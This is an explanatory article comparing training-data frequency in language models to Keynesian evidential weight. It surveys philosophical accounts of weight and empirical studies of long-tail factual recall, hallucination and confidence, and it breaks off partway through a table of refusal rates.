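# Training-data frequency as an analogue of evidential weight in language models

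## How does the weight of evidence differ from the probability of a claim?

A probability expresses how likely a claim is given the available evidence, but not how much evidence there is. Philosophers call that amount evidential weight, and for a century they have disagreed about how to measure it and whether anyone needs it. The question has come up again with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn facts from enormous collections of text, in which some facts appear many thousands of times and others once or twice, and they use probabilities to produce their answers. One suggestion is that the number of times a fact appears in the text plays the same role for a model as the amount of evidence does for a careful reasoner.

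### Two coins

Coin A has landed heads 5 times in 10 tosses. Coin B has landed heads 500 times in 1,000. A common way to work out the probability of heads on the next toss starts from a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the tossing begins. If a coin then shows k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads next time is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

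Laplace's rule of succession gives 6/12 for coin A and 501/1,002 for coin B, so 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands tails ten times in a row, the probability of heads drops to 6/22, about 0.27, for coin A, but only to 501/1,012, about 0.495, for coin B.

Laplace's rule follows from Beta-Bernoulli updating. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads, θ. A beta distribution, Beta(a, b), assigns each value of θ a probability density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Each head multiplies this expression by θ and each tail multiplies it by 1−θ, so k heads in n tosses turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The mean of the new distribution, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is the probability of heads on the next toss. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), this becomes Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2).

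A prior of this kind has the same effect as having already watched a heads and b tails. Its pseudo-count, the number of observations it is worth when new ones come in, is therefore a + b. Call the pseudo-count N, and let m new tosses arrive. Then

new probability = N/(N + m) × old probability + m/(N + m) × share of heads in the new tosses.

Before the run of tails, N is 12 for coin A and 1,002 for coin B. After it, the ten tails make up nearly half of coin A's total and about one per cent of coin B's.

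The probability an agent gives to a claim is its credence. An agent should have the same credence in heads for both coins, but its credence for coin B rests on a hundred times as many tosses and so has more evidential weight. That credence is also more resilient, meaning that new evidence changes it less. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models, comparing 1 head in 2 tosses with 20 in 40. They define the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth. They don't count the prior's two imaginary tosses, so by their definition the belief about coin A has a weight of 10 and the belief about coin B a weight of 1,000.

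| | No tosses | Coin A (5 of 10) | Coin B (500 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads next | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pseudo-count | 2 | 12 | 1,002 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0.289 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| Probability of two heads in a row | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| Probability of heads after ten tails | 0.083 | 0.273 | 0.495 |

### Keynes and the amount of evidence

The classic discussion is a short chapter in *A Treatise on Probability* by the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921). For Keynes, the probability of an argument depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, so a new piece of evidence can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. Weight increases with every relevant piece of evidence, because we then have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". It is lowest when there is no evidence beyond the meaning of the claim itself. Keynes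 says metaphorically that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. Coin A's record, for example, has a sum of 10 and a difference of 0.

A claim and its denial always have the same weight, because any evidence relevant to one is equally relevant to the other. Evidence that points in both directions also adds weight. For example, a head followed by a tail leaves coin A's probability at 0.5 but adds two tosses to its weight.

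Keynes was much less sure that weight can be measured. He thought we could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases. The safest is when both arguments support the same conclusion and one includes all the evidence in the other, plus more. This case covers coin A after 10 tosses and after 1,000, but not, strictly, two different coins, let alone a coin and a rumour. The beta model makes weights comparable by using the toss as a unit and assuming that every toss counts equally, but outside games of chance there is no such ready-made unit.

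Keynes also rejected two ways of explaining weight by means of probability. He denied that a weightier argument is more likely to be right, because a probability states a relation between evidence and conclusion, and that relation holds just as accurately for a little evidence as for a lot. He also denied that weight is just a small margin of error. He granted that error usually shrinks as evidence accumulates but held that it need not, and the coin model supports him. After ten tails in ten tosses, the standard deviation for θ is 0.077. If the eleventh toss is heads, the standard deviation rises to 0.096 because the result was a surprise. The pseudo-count still increases by one, so there is more evidence but less precision.

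Keynes did not know whether weight matters in practice. It seemed plausible to him that a person deciding what to do should take it into account, but he struggled to think of a clear example. He returned to the idea in *The General Theory*, where he remarked that it would be foolish to rely heavily on very uncertain matters. A footnote there distinguishes "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers readers to his earlier chapter on weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) starts from that passage.

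### Resilience and specificity

Keynes's chapter describes the evidence behind a credence, whereas *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1977), examines how a credence responds to new information. Skyrms's measure starts with a list of things one might learn. Resiliency is 1 minus the largest shift in credence that could result from learning any combination of them that leaves the claim open. If the list consists of the results of ten tosses after the one in question, the largest shift occurs when all ten are alike, and resiliency is 0.77 for coin A and 0.995 for coin B. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes resilience more briefly as invariance under conditionalisation, which means updating on new information. Resilience is always relative to a list, so a credence can change little after more tosses but collapse if someone inspects the coin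 and finds tails on both sides.

Evidential weight tends to make a belief resilient, but a belief can also be resilient with little or no evidence behind it. Someone who has never seen a coin tossed and starts with the prior Beta(501, 501) will respond to ten tails exactly as the owner of coin B does, despite having no evidence for the belief. Schwarz describes a better-justified case, in which detailed knowledge of how a coin is made and flipped makes a credence of one half highly resilient without a long record of tosses. A pseudo-count therefore measures how many observations a belief is worth when new ones arrive, but it does not show whether the belief came from evidence.

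In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), James Joyce distinguished three properties of evidence. Its balance is how decisively it supports or counts against a claim. Its weight, as in Keynes, is the gross amount of relevant evidence. Joyce added specificity, the degree to which the evidence discriminates between the claim and its alternatives. If damp has made half the entries in a log of 1,000 coin tosses unreadable, and nobody knows whether more heads or tails were lost, the log still holds a lot of evidence, but it is compatible with a wide range of chances of heads. Joyce thought that a single probability misrepresents evidence like this, and that a set of probabilities better represents the state it leaves us in.

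### Good's weight of evidence

The phrase "weight of evidence" also has a quite different meaning, which comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good defines it as the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the evidence E if a hypothesis H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false.

W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ]

When both hypotheses fix exact probabilities for the evidence, the ratio inside the brackets is a likelihood ratio. Taking the logarithm makes evidence additive. The odds on a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Adding the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds.

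With base-10 logarithms, Turing called the unit a ban and a tenth of it a deciban. He used these units to measure how strongly a run of cipher text supported a guess. When Good pointed out that this was an application of Bayes's theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so". Good gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable on the loaded die, which gives a factor of 2, or 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other face gives a factor of 4/5, or about 1 deciban against. To judge the die, one adds the decibans in favour from each roll and subtracts those against.

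That total can fall as well as rise, but Keynes's weight can only rise. For the claim that the next toss will be heads, both records leave the odds at evens, so Good's quantity is zero for each coin, although coin B has a hundred times the weight in Keynes's sense. For the claim that the coin is fair rather than having a 0.6 chance of heads, coin A's record gives 0.9 decibans in favour of fairness and coin B's gives 89. Unlike Keynes's weight, Good's quantity has a direction, because it measures how far the evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival.

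*Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) defines "weight of evidence" differently, as the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. If a coin is either double-headed or fair, a single head gives the double-headed hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + ½), or 2/3. This puts Good's comparison on a scale from 0 to 1, and after a hundred heads in a row the weight is almost 1. Because of this confusion over the phrase, William Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, prefers "weight of argument" for Keynes's idea. "Log likelihood ratio" is a safer name for Good's measure when "evidential weight" is used to mean the amount of evidence.

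In the printed discussion of Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Good's quantity, the log likelihood ratio, does not serve the purpose Keynes had in mind. Seidenfeld read Keynes as working towards a stopping rule, a way to tell when one has gathered enough evidence to act. A log likelihood ratio of zero does not settle that, because it can result from no evidence or from a million evenly split coin tosses.

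### Is weight a second quantity?

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in a 1958 note that evenly split coin tosses refute the idea that probability is a degree of rational belief. He called the problem the paradox of ideal evidence. Suppose we know nothing about a penny and give heads on some future toss a probability of 1/2. We then learn that a million tosses of this penny produced 500,000 heads, give or take 20. The probability of heads on the future toss is still 1/2. By the ordinary definition, evidence that leaves a claim's probability unchanged is irrelevant to the claim. The million observations are therefore irrelevant, and our degree of rational belief should be the same with or without them, which Popper found startling. The theory he was attacking measures rational belief on a single scale. One could add a second measure, for reliability or weight, but Popper thought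 that doing so would concede that a single scale is not enough.

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the leading defenders of subjective probability, wrote to Popper that March, saying he saw no paradox. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) prints the letter. Savage argued that the two situations give the same probability of heads on one toss but different probabilities of heads on two tosses in a row. Someone who has seen the million tosses will give two heads a probability of 1/4. Someone who knows nothing about the penny should give it a higher probability, because a first head is some reason to expect a second. With a uniform prior, that probability is 1/3. In the table above, coin A falls between these values at 0.269, and coin B is already very close to 1/4. Savage wrote that evidence cannot affect the opinions of anyone who would say 1/4 with no evidence at all.

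Stigler puts the reply in general terms. A Bayesian's opinion about a coin is a distribution over the possible chances of heads, and 1/2 is only its mean. The million tosses leave the mean unchanged but concentrate the distribution tightly around it, and Stigler identifies the true weight of evidence with that concentration. On this view, weight needs no separate theory because it is already part of the distribution, and Popper overlooked it by attending only to the mean. Popper's answer to Savage did not address the mathematical point but argued that physics needs an objective theory of probability regardless. He reprinted the note in 1959, essentially unchanged.

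This reply seems right about the penny, and Popper's paradox does not affect anyone who reasons with whole distributions. Part of his point still holds, because concentration tracks weight only most of the time, as the surprising eleventh toss showed, and because many claims, such as those about the capital of Australia, involve no chance for a distribution to range over. Those claims require Savage's version of the point, which needs no hidden chance and looks at how credences in different claims are related and how each would change on learning another. Peden instead measures weight by imprecision. Scant evidence supports only a wide interval of probabilities, while plentiful evidence supports a narrow one, so the million tosses narrow the interval around 1/2.

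All these answers place weight in the full pattern of an agent's probabilities, or in a set of them, so it cannot be recovered from one number for one claim. With language models, people often have only one number for one answer.

### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being next. After "The capital of Australia is", most of the probability should go to "Canberra". If an answer takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This next-token probability is the nearest thing a model has to a credence, but it fits only loosely because it applies to a continuation of the text, and different continuations can express the same belief. For example, the model may divide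 the probability between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra".

The probabilities come from pretraining, the long first phase of training, which uses a corpus of trillions of tokens. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the model's many billions of parameters to make that token a little more probable. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

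Suppose that one opening phrase occurs n times in the corpus, and one particular word follows it k times. If the model could set its probability for that word independently of everything else, the total penalty would be smallest at p = k/n. That probability is 0.5 whether the word follows 5 times in 10 or 500 times in 1,000, so pretraining rewards the right proportion at that phrase, regardless of n. But n may still affect the model, because the same parameters serve every phrase in the corpus, and a thousand repetitions adjust them many more times than ten do.

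A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen, before it outputs probabilities. Each layer computes a hidden state for each token position, which is a list of numbers, commonly several thousand long. Each layer revises the previous layer's hidden states, and the model turns the last one into next-token probabilities. A hidden state can therefore hold much more information than the probabilities reveal. Two different hidden states can lead to the same probability for "Canberra", much as two different beta distributions can have the same mean.

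Researchers train probes to find out what hidden states contain. A probe is a deliberately simple model, usually a linear or logistic regression, that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. For example, researchers might collect the hidden states for several thousand statements, label each statement true or false, fit the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test statements, the hidden states contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it.

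The usual measure of a probe that sorts cases into two classes is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe for truth gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe that gave every true statement 0.99 and every false one 0.9 would reach 1, although 0.9 is far too high for a false statement.

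### Mentions as tosses

The proposed analogy treats each mention of a fact in the training text as one observation. The probability that a model gives to an answer corresponds to the credence, and training frequency, the number of times the fact or the names in it appear in the pretraining corpus, corresponds to the number of tosses. Nobody can read trillions of tokens to find the sentences that state a given fact, so researchers mostly use a co-occurrence count, which is the number of passages or documents in which the fact's subject and object both appear. This suits Keynes's idea rather well, because a passage denying that Canberra is the capital of Australia contains both names and adds to the count, just as a tail adds to the number of tosses.

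Suppose that a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia, and gives some village the same probability as the birthplace of a minor Victorian botanist. Australia and Canberra appear together in a vast number of documents, while the botanist and the village appear together in, say, two. If mentions count as evidence in the way coin tosses do, Canberra is like coin B, and the village has even less evidence behind it than coin A. One contrary sentence should then shift the answer about the botanist a lot and the answer about Australia hardly at all. This is the strong form of the analogy, in which the number of mentions works as a pseudo-count. A weaker form requires only that the hidden states carry some information about that number beyond what the probability of 0.6 already carries.

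## Are language models less accurate and less confident about rarely mentioned facts?

If mentions work like tosses, their number should affect how a model answers. It clearly affects accuracy: models get rarely mentioned facts wrong more often than common ones, and one experiment lowered accuracy by removing documents from the training data. The effect on confidence is less simple because researchers measure confidence in several ways: the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, how often repeated samples agree, the certainty the model states in words, and whether it answers at all. These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer.

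### Counting relevant documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made an early large-scale measurement of accuracy. For each question, they used the co-occurrence count described earlier, which is the number of training documents that mention both an entity in the question and the answer. If the question asked which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found entities with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora took about three weeks. They then ran it on the questions and accepted answers of two standard quiz collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. They dropped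 questions with a count of zero, because the linker had probably missed something.

Documents counted as relevant do not always state the fact. The researchers read one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something useful. This makes the count of relevant documents rough, but it still correlated closely with accuracy. The largest model in the openly released BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when they had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when they had around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. The GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a different corpus, showed the same pattern.

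Models do worse on questions about obscure things because they have trouble recalling the answer from training, not because the questions are harder in themselves. When Kandpal and colleagues let people read the relevant Wikipedia text, those people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when the prompt included the right paragraph. The researchers also counted the documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither did among facts with fewer than five relevant documents. Frequent mentions of Dante, for example, do not help a model much in linking him to Florence unless the two appear together.

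To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 corpus. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant-document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had originally had only a few, both models did badly and the difference was small. This is good evidence that the documents cause the higher accuracy. It is weaker evidence about how accuracy changes with the number of documents, because the experiment reduced every count to zero and didn't test smaller reductions, such as from 1,000 to 100. The second model also had 30 per cent less training, which the researchers allowed for only by restricting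 the comparison to the affected questions.

They also estimated how large a model would have to be to make up for the missing documents. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task, though the paper's introduction gives 10^15. The larger figure is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The estimate is a poor forecast for later models with different data and training, because it is based on how slowly one family of models improved with size when little else changed.

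Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar result using monthly Wikipedia page views as a substitute for training frequency. They wrote 14,000 questions, known as PopQA, and found that accuracy rose with page views for almost every kind of question. One exception was questions about which country something belongs to, which models answered well at all levels of popularity, probably because a name often indicates the country. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 per cent and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 per cent.

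In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted entities by popularity and divided them into a head, a torso and a tail, each accounting for a third of the total popularity. In their film database, the head contained 767 titles and the tail more than 7.5 million. GPT-4 correctly answered 40 per cent of questions about head entities, 33 per cent about torso entities and 19 per cent about tail entities.

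*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), traces this pattern partly to the mechanics of training. On average, the training updates that reinforce a fact are proportional to its share of the corpus. A rare fact produces few of these updates, and later training on more common material can undo them. A mention may therefore leave almost no trace in a model, unlike a coin toss, which stays in the record once someone has written it down.

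### Recall in the course of training

These early studies examined models that are now old, and only after training had finished. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a newer model, OLMo-7B, through its training. Its developers had released its corpus and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers tested each checkpoint on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and obtained a co-occurrence count for each fact in each language.

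After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, the count was only weakly related to recall. By 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the chance of correct recall had reached 0.95, and at 400,000 steps it was 0.93. English accuracy rose to about 80 per cent within 50,000 steps and changed little afterwards.

The correlation of 0.93 describes average recall at each level of frequency, and individual facts are much less predictable. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones. For English, the cut-off was 108 documents, and it classified 82 per cent of facts correctly. The model recalled about 80 per cent of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have been nearly as accurate. The best cut-offs for Spanish and Catalan classified 60 and 63 per cent of facts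 correctly.

Many of the failures in other languages were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. In Catalan there were 384 of them, nearly a third of the facts. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English text, where the facts were common. The recalled facts were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a place is on. The model's hidden states for these questions were also more similar to those for the English versions than they were for the rare facts it missed. A mention in one language can therefore support an answer in another, so a count in a single language can understate the training evidence behind an answer.

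### Open-ended questions and newer models

Quiz questions test only the facts that someone thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, prompted models to list every fact they could about an entity, and compared the lists with a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. They measured recall, the share of the facts in those texts that a model listed, and precision, the share of the model's statements that the texts supported.

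An experiment from June 2026 used 200 entities from each of three bands of popularity, measured by the number of statements about an entity on Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia.

| Statements on Wikidata | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | Llama 4 Scout recall | Llama 4 Scout precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.340 | 0.690 | 0.354 | 0.374 | 0.092 | 0.464 |
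| 20 to 49 | 0.340 | 0.642 | 0.368 | 0.428 | 0.092 | 0.430 |
| 50 or more | 0.472 | 0.622 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.086 | 0.434 |

Only DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both coverage and the share of its statements supported by the reference texts as popularity rose. GPT-5.4 covered more of the available information about the most popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements was supported. Llama 4 Scout covered so little about any entity that popularity made little difference.

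GPT-5.4's falling precision does not show that it makes more mistakes about famous things. The prompt asked for 50 to 100 facts or more about very popular subjects and as few as five or ten about obscure ones, so the model had to include less obvious facts about the popular subjects. The reference texts are also incomplete, probably more so for famous entities, because more has been written about them. In the benchmark's main run, the texts contradicted fewer than 5 per cent of GPT-5.4's statements and neither confirmed nor contradicted 28 per cent, but these undecided statements lower precision just as false ones do. With 500 sampled statements in each band, chance alone could move each precision figure by a couple of points. The experiment does establish that accuracy per statement depends on how much a model asserts, an effect that a quiz with one answer per question cannot reveal.

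### Facts seen only once

One theory uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in a model's corpus to predict how many false statements the model will produce. It starts from an estimate by Turing that Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus consists of statements drawn at random from some source. The chance that the next statement drawn will be new is about equal to the share of statements in the corpus that occur only once. This is because a statement picked at random from the corpus can stand in for the next one, and it is new to the rest of the corpus only if it occurs once. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people who appear nowhere else in the corpus, then about 20 per cent of future ones should concern people the corpus has not covered.

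Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to models that write text. A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability really do turn up about that often. A calibrated model trained on those 1,000 statements should devote about 20 per cent of its output to birthdays that it has not seen. But nothing in the corpus fixes the birthday of an unseen person, and only one date in the year is right. Nearly all of that 20 per cent will therefore be false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement of this kind a hallucination, and the argument gives a minimum for how often it must happen:

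hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training statements, m grows as plausible falsehoods outnumber facts by more, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The last two terms are usually small. When δ is 0.01, the square root is 0.06 for 10,000 statements and 0.006 for a million. Miscalibration is the important term, because a model can avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. A model that only recited its corpus would never hallucinate, but it would be badly miscalibrated because it would give no probability to the 20 per cent of statements it had not seen.

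The argument applies only to arbitrary facts, which one has to be told. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts them with systematic facts, which follow from rules. A sum such as 17 + 38 may never appear in the corpus, yet a model that has learned to add can get it right. The argument also does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles probably appear many times in a large corpus, so there is no statistical reason that a model must invent them. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the hallucination rate of a calibrated model should roughly equal the total probability of what it has not seen, but that this result weakens as the corpus grows relative to the number of plausible statements outside it.

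In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to questions and answers. They count the questions that appear exactly once in training with a real answer, excluding responses such as "I don't know". They observe that models, by contrast, seldom make mistakes about dates as widely repeated as Einstein's birthday.

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a film record based only on the item before it. They varied how often records repeated, and as the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. They then further trained four older language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies, and these models also hallucinated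 less when fewer biographies appeared only once.

Their second experiment tested the effect of miscalibration. Near the end of training, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times. In the smallest T5 model, the hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent, although 28 per cent of the facts still appeared only once. The repetition made the model overconfident about a few biographies, so it wrote less about people it had barely learned about. In the GPT-2 models, however, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8 to 10 per cent. The tests support the predicted direction, but only on small models and artificial data. They do not measure how many of a current chatbot's errors come from facts seen once.

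The theory offers limited support for the analogy with evidence. It uses counts to estimate how much the evidence leaves out, which the probability of a single claim cannot show. But it concerns a model's output as a whole, and does not imply that the model gives a lower probability to each fact it has seen only once.

### The probability of an answer

On average, models give lower probabilities to text about obscure things. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark in three languages, found higher perplexity for texts about long-tail entities than for texts about head entities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is an indirect guide to confidence in an answer, because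 an unusual name is an improbable string of letters whether or not the model has learned the facts about what it names.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence. They did not have the models' training data, so they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. They then correlated confidence with this count, holding the popularity of each entity constant.

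The correlations across the six models ranged from 0.17 to 0.60 for films and from 0.36 to 0.61 for songs. They were close to zero or weakly positive for basketball players. Few articles mention both a player and a birthplace, so the number of such articles could not vary much between players.

The models also gave higher probabilities to wrong answers about films and songs when those answers shared more articles with the subject, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.66. For instance, a model might name a film's producer as its director. The producer and the film appear together in many articles, but those articles are not evidence that the producer directed it. The models' confidence seems to depend at least partly on how often the subject and answer appear together, whether or not those articles support the answer.

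The evidence that models favour famous names in their wrong answers is less clear. Between 40 and 70 per cent of the mistakes named an entity more popular than the right answer. The effect was strongest for basketball, where GPT-3.5 tended to answer with one of a small set of well-known cities. For films, though, its typical wrong answer was a much less famous person than the real director.

Even when a fact is rarely mentioned, a model can be almost certain of a wrong answer and give the right one hardly any chance. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which models had given a probability of at least 0.95, and checked where the first token of the right answer ranked among the possible tokens. For Mistral-7B, its median rank was 6 on TriviaQA, where most facts are common, but 42 on the more obscure PopQA. In about a third of the PopQA cases, it was not among the top 100.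 This rank cannot serve as a warning, because finding it requires already knowing the right answer.

### Counts over 1.3 trillion tokens

Counts might still help to detect errors that probabilities miss. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models with a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They built a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus, to quickly count how often any string of tokens appears. They counted the strings of one to five tokens in each question, the shorter strings in the model's answer, and the answer as a whole. They also counted key phrases that another model picked out of the questions, such as "Communist Manifesto".

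The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, both without accompanying text, and from CoQA, where the answer is normally a phrase in a passage given to the model. For the main results, an answer counted as wrong unless it exactly matched an accepted one.

The counts alone were weak predictors. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the question counts gave an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. They were not useful on CoQA, because the model could read the answer in the passage. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the log-probability of the model's own answer was a better predictor than any count of strings in the questions or answers.

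More common answers tended to be right more often, but only up to a certain frequency. Beyond that, very frequent answers were often wrong because they tended to be stock phrases or scraps of the prompt's format rather than the names of real things. On CoQA, by contrast, the more often an answer phrase appeared in the corpus, the more likely it was to be correct, though this link was much weaker when the researchers accepted approximate matches.

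Next they trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones on sets with equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. One version used only the answer's log-probability, and a fuller version added the question's log-probability and the best counts. The table below gives the classifiers' mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last three columns come from a small decision tree, which classifies each answer using at most three yes-or-no tests.

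| | One cut-off on log-probability | Tree, log-probability only | Tree, raw counts added | Tree, count ratios added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.772 ± 0.025 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.552 ± 0.141 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.712 ± 0.008 |

Raw counts added about one percentage point on TriviaQA and slightly more on CoQA, both within or close to the spread between runs. They added 14 points on NQ-Open. The last column replaces raw counts with ratios, which compare how often a string occurs with how often its opening tokens occur. These ratios resemble the earlier k/n and the raw counts resemble n, so one could conclude from the NQ-Open row that the amount of evidence is more informative than the proportion.

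The NQ-Open results don't support a strong conclusion because they varied a great deal from run to run. A neural network given the same raw counts improved only from 0.546 to 0.588, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Some of the tree's gain also came from catching formatting errors, in which the model printed the marker that introduces a question instead of an answer. One branch of a tree, which held 57 wrong outputs, caught many of these. Detecting such errors is useful, but it is unrelated to how much evidence the model had.

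Ni and colleagues got much better results from counts. Their count alone sorted right answers from wrong ones 88 per cent of the time for films and 87 per cent for songs, compared with 82 and 81 per cent for the probability. For basketball, the count did worse, at 62 per cent against 69. The main reason for their better results is probably that they counted articles linking the subject to the model's answer, which comes closer to counting mentions of a fact, whereas a string count covers every use of the words. Also, 44 per cent of the five-token strings in the NQ-Open questions never occur in the corpus, although the facts behind them may occur often.

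Combining the count with the probability worked best, raising the AUROC across Ni and colleagues' three datasets from 0.84 for the probability alone to 0.88. The same kind of network given only the probability stayed at 0.84, so the gain did not come merely from fitting a more flexible formula. That network did correct most of the models' general overconfidence without any counts. The count helped distinguish between answers to which the model had given similar probabilities, as one would hope from a measure of evidential weight. But the count came from Wikipedia, so the result does not show that the models themselves hold the same information.

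### Agreement and stated confidence

Ni and colleagues' results show that a model's measured confidence depends heavily on the method. Besides using token probability, they measured the same models' confidence by agreement, sampling ten more answers to each question (three for GPT-3.5) and checking whether they had the same meaning. They also asked each model to judge whether it could answer correctly. On questions that the models got wrong, average confidence was 0.77 by token probability, 0.49 by the models' own judgement and 0.32 by agreement. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones 77 per cent of the time, about as well as probability did, compared with 63 per cent for the models' own judgement.

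Ni and colleagues did not break agreement or stated confidence down by popularity, so these averages don't show whether either falls as facts become rarer. Agreement might be expected to fall, because a model with little evidence could guess differently each time. But if a model falls back on the same few big cities whenever it lacks a player's birthplace, its answers could agree without any evidence. Badhe and colleagues report in their survey that models asked about rare topics often produce fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. They also report that post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well, can have the opposite effect on stated confidence by making models hedge or decline when a question is obscure.

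### Refusing to answer

Refusal is the only form of low confidence that several studies report by popularity. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right, got wrong or declined.

| | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 unsure | Llama 2-70B right | Llama 2-70B wrong | Llama 2-70B unsure |
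|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 |
| Torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 |
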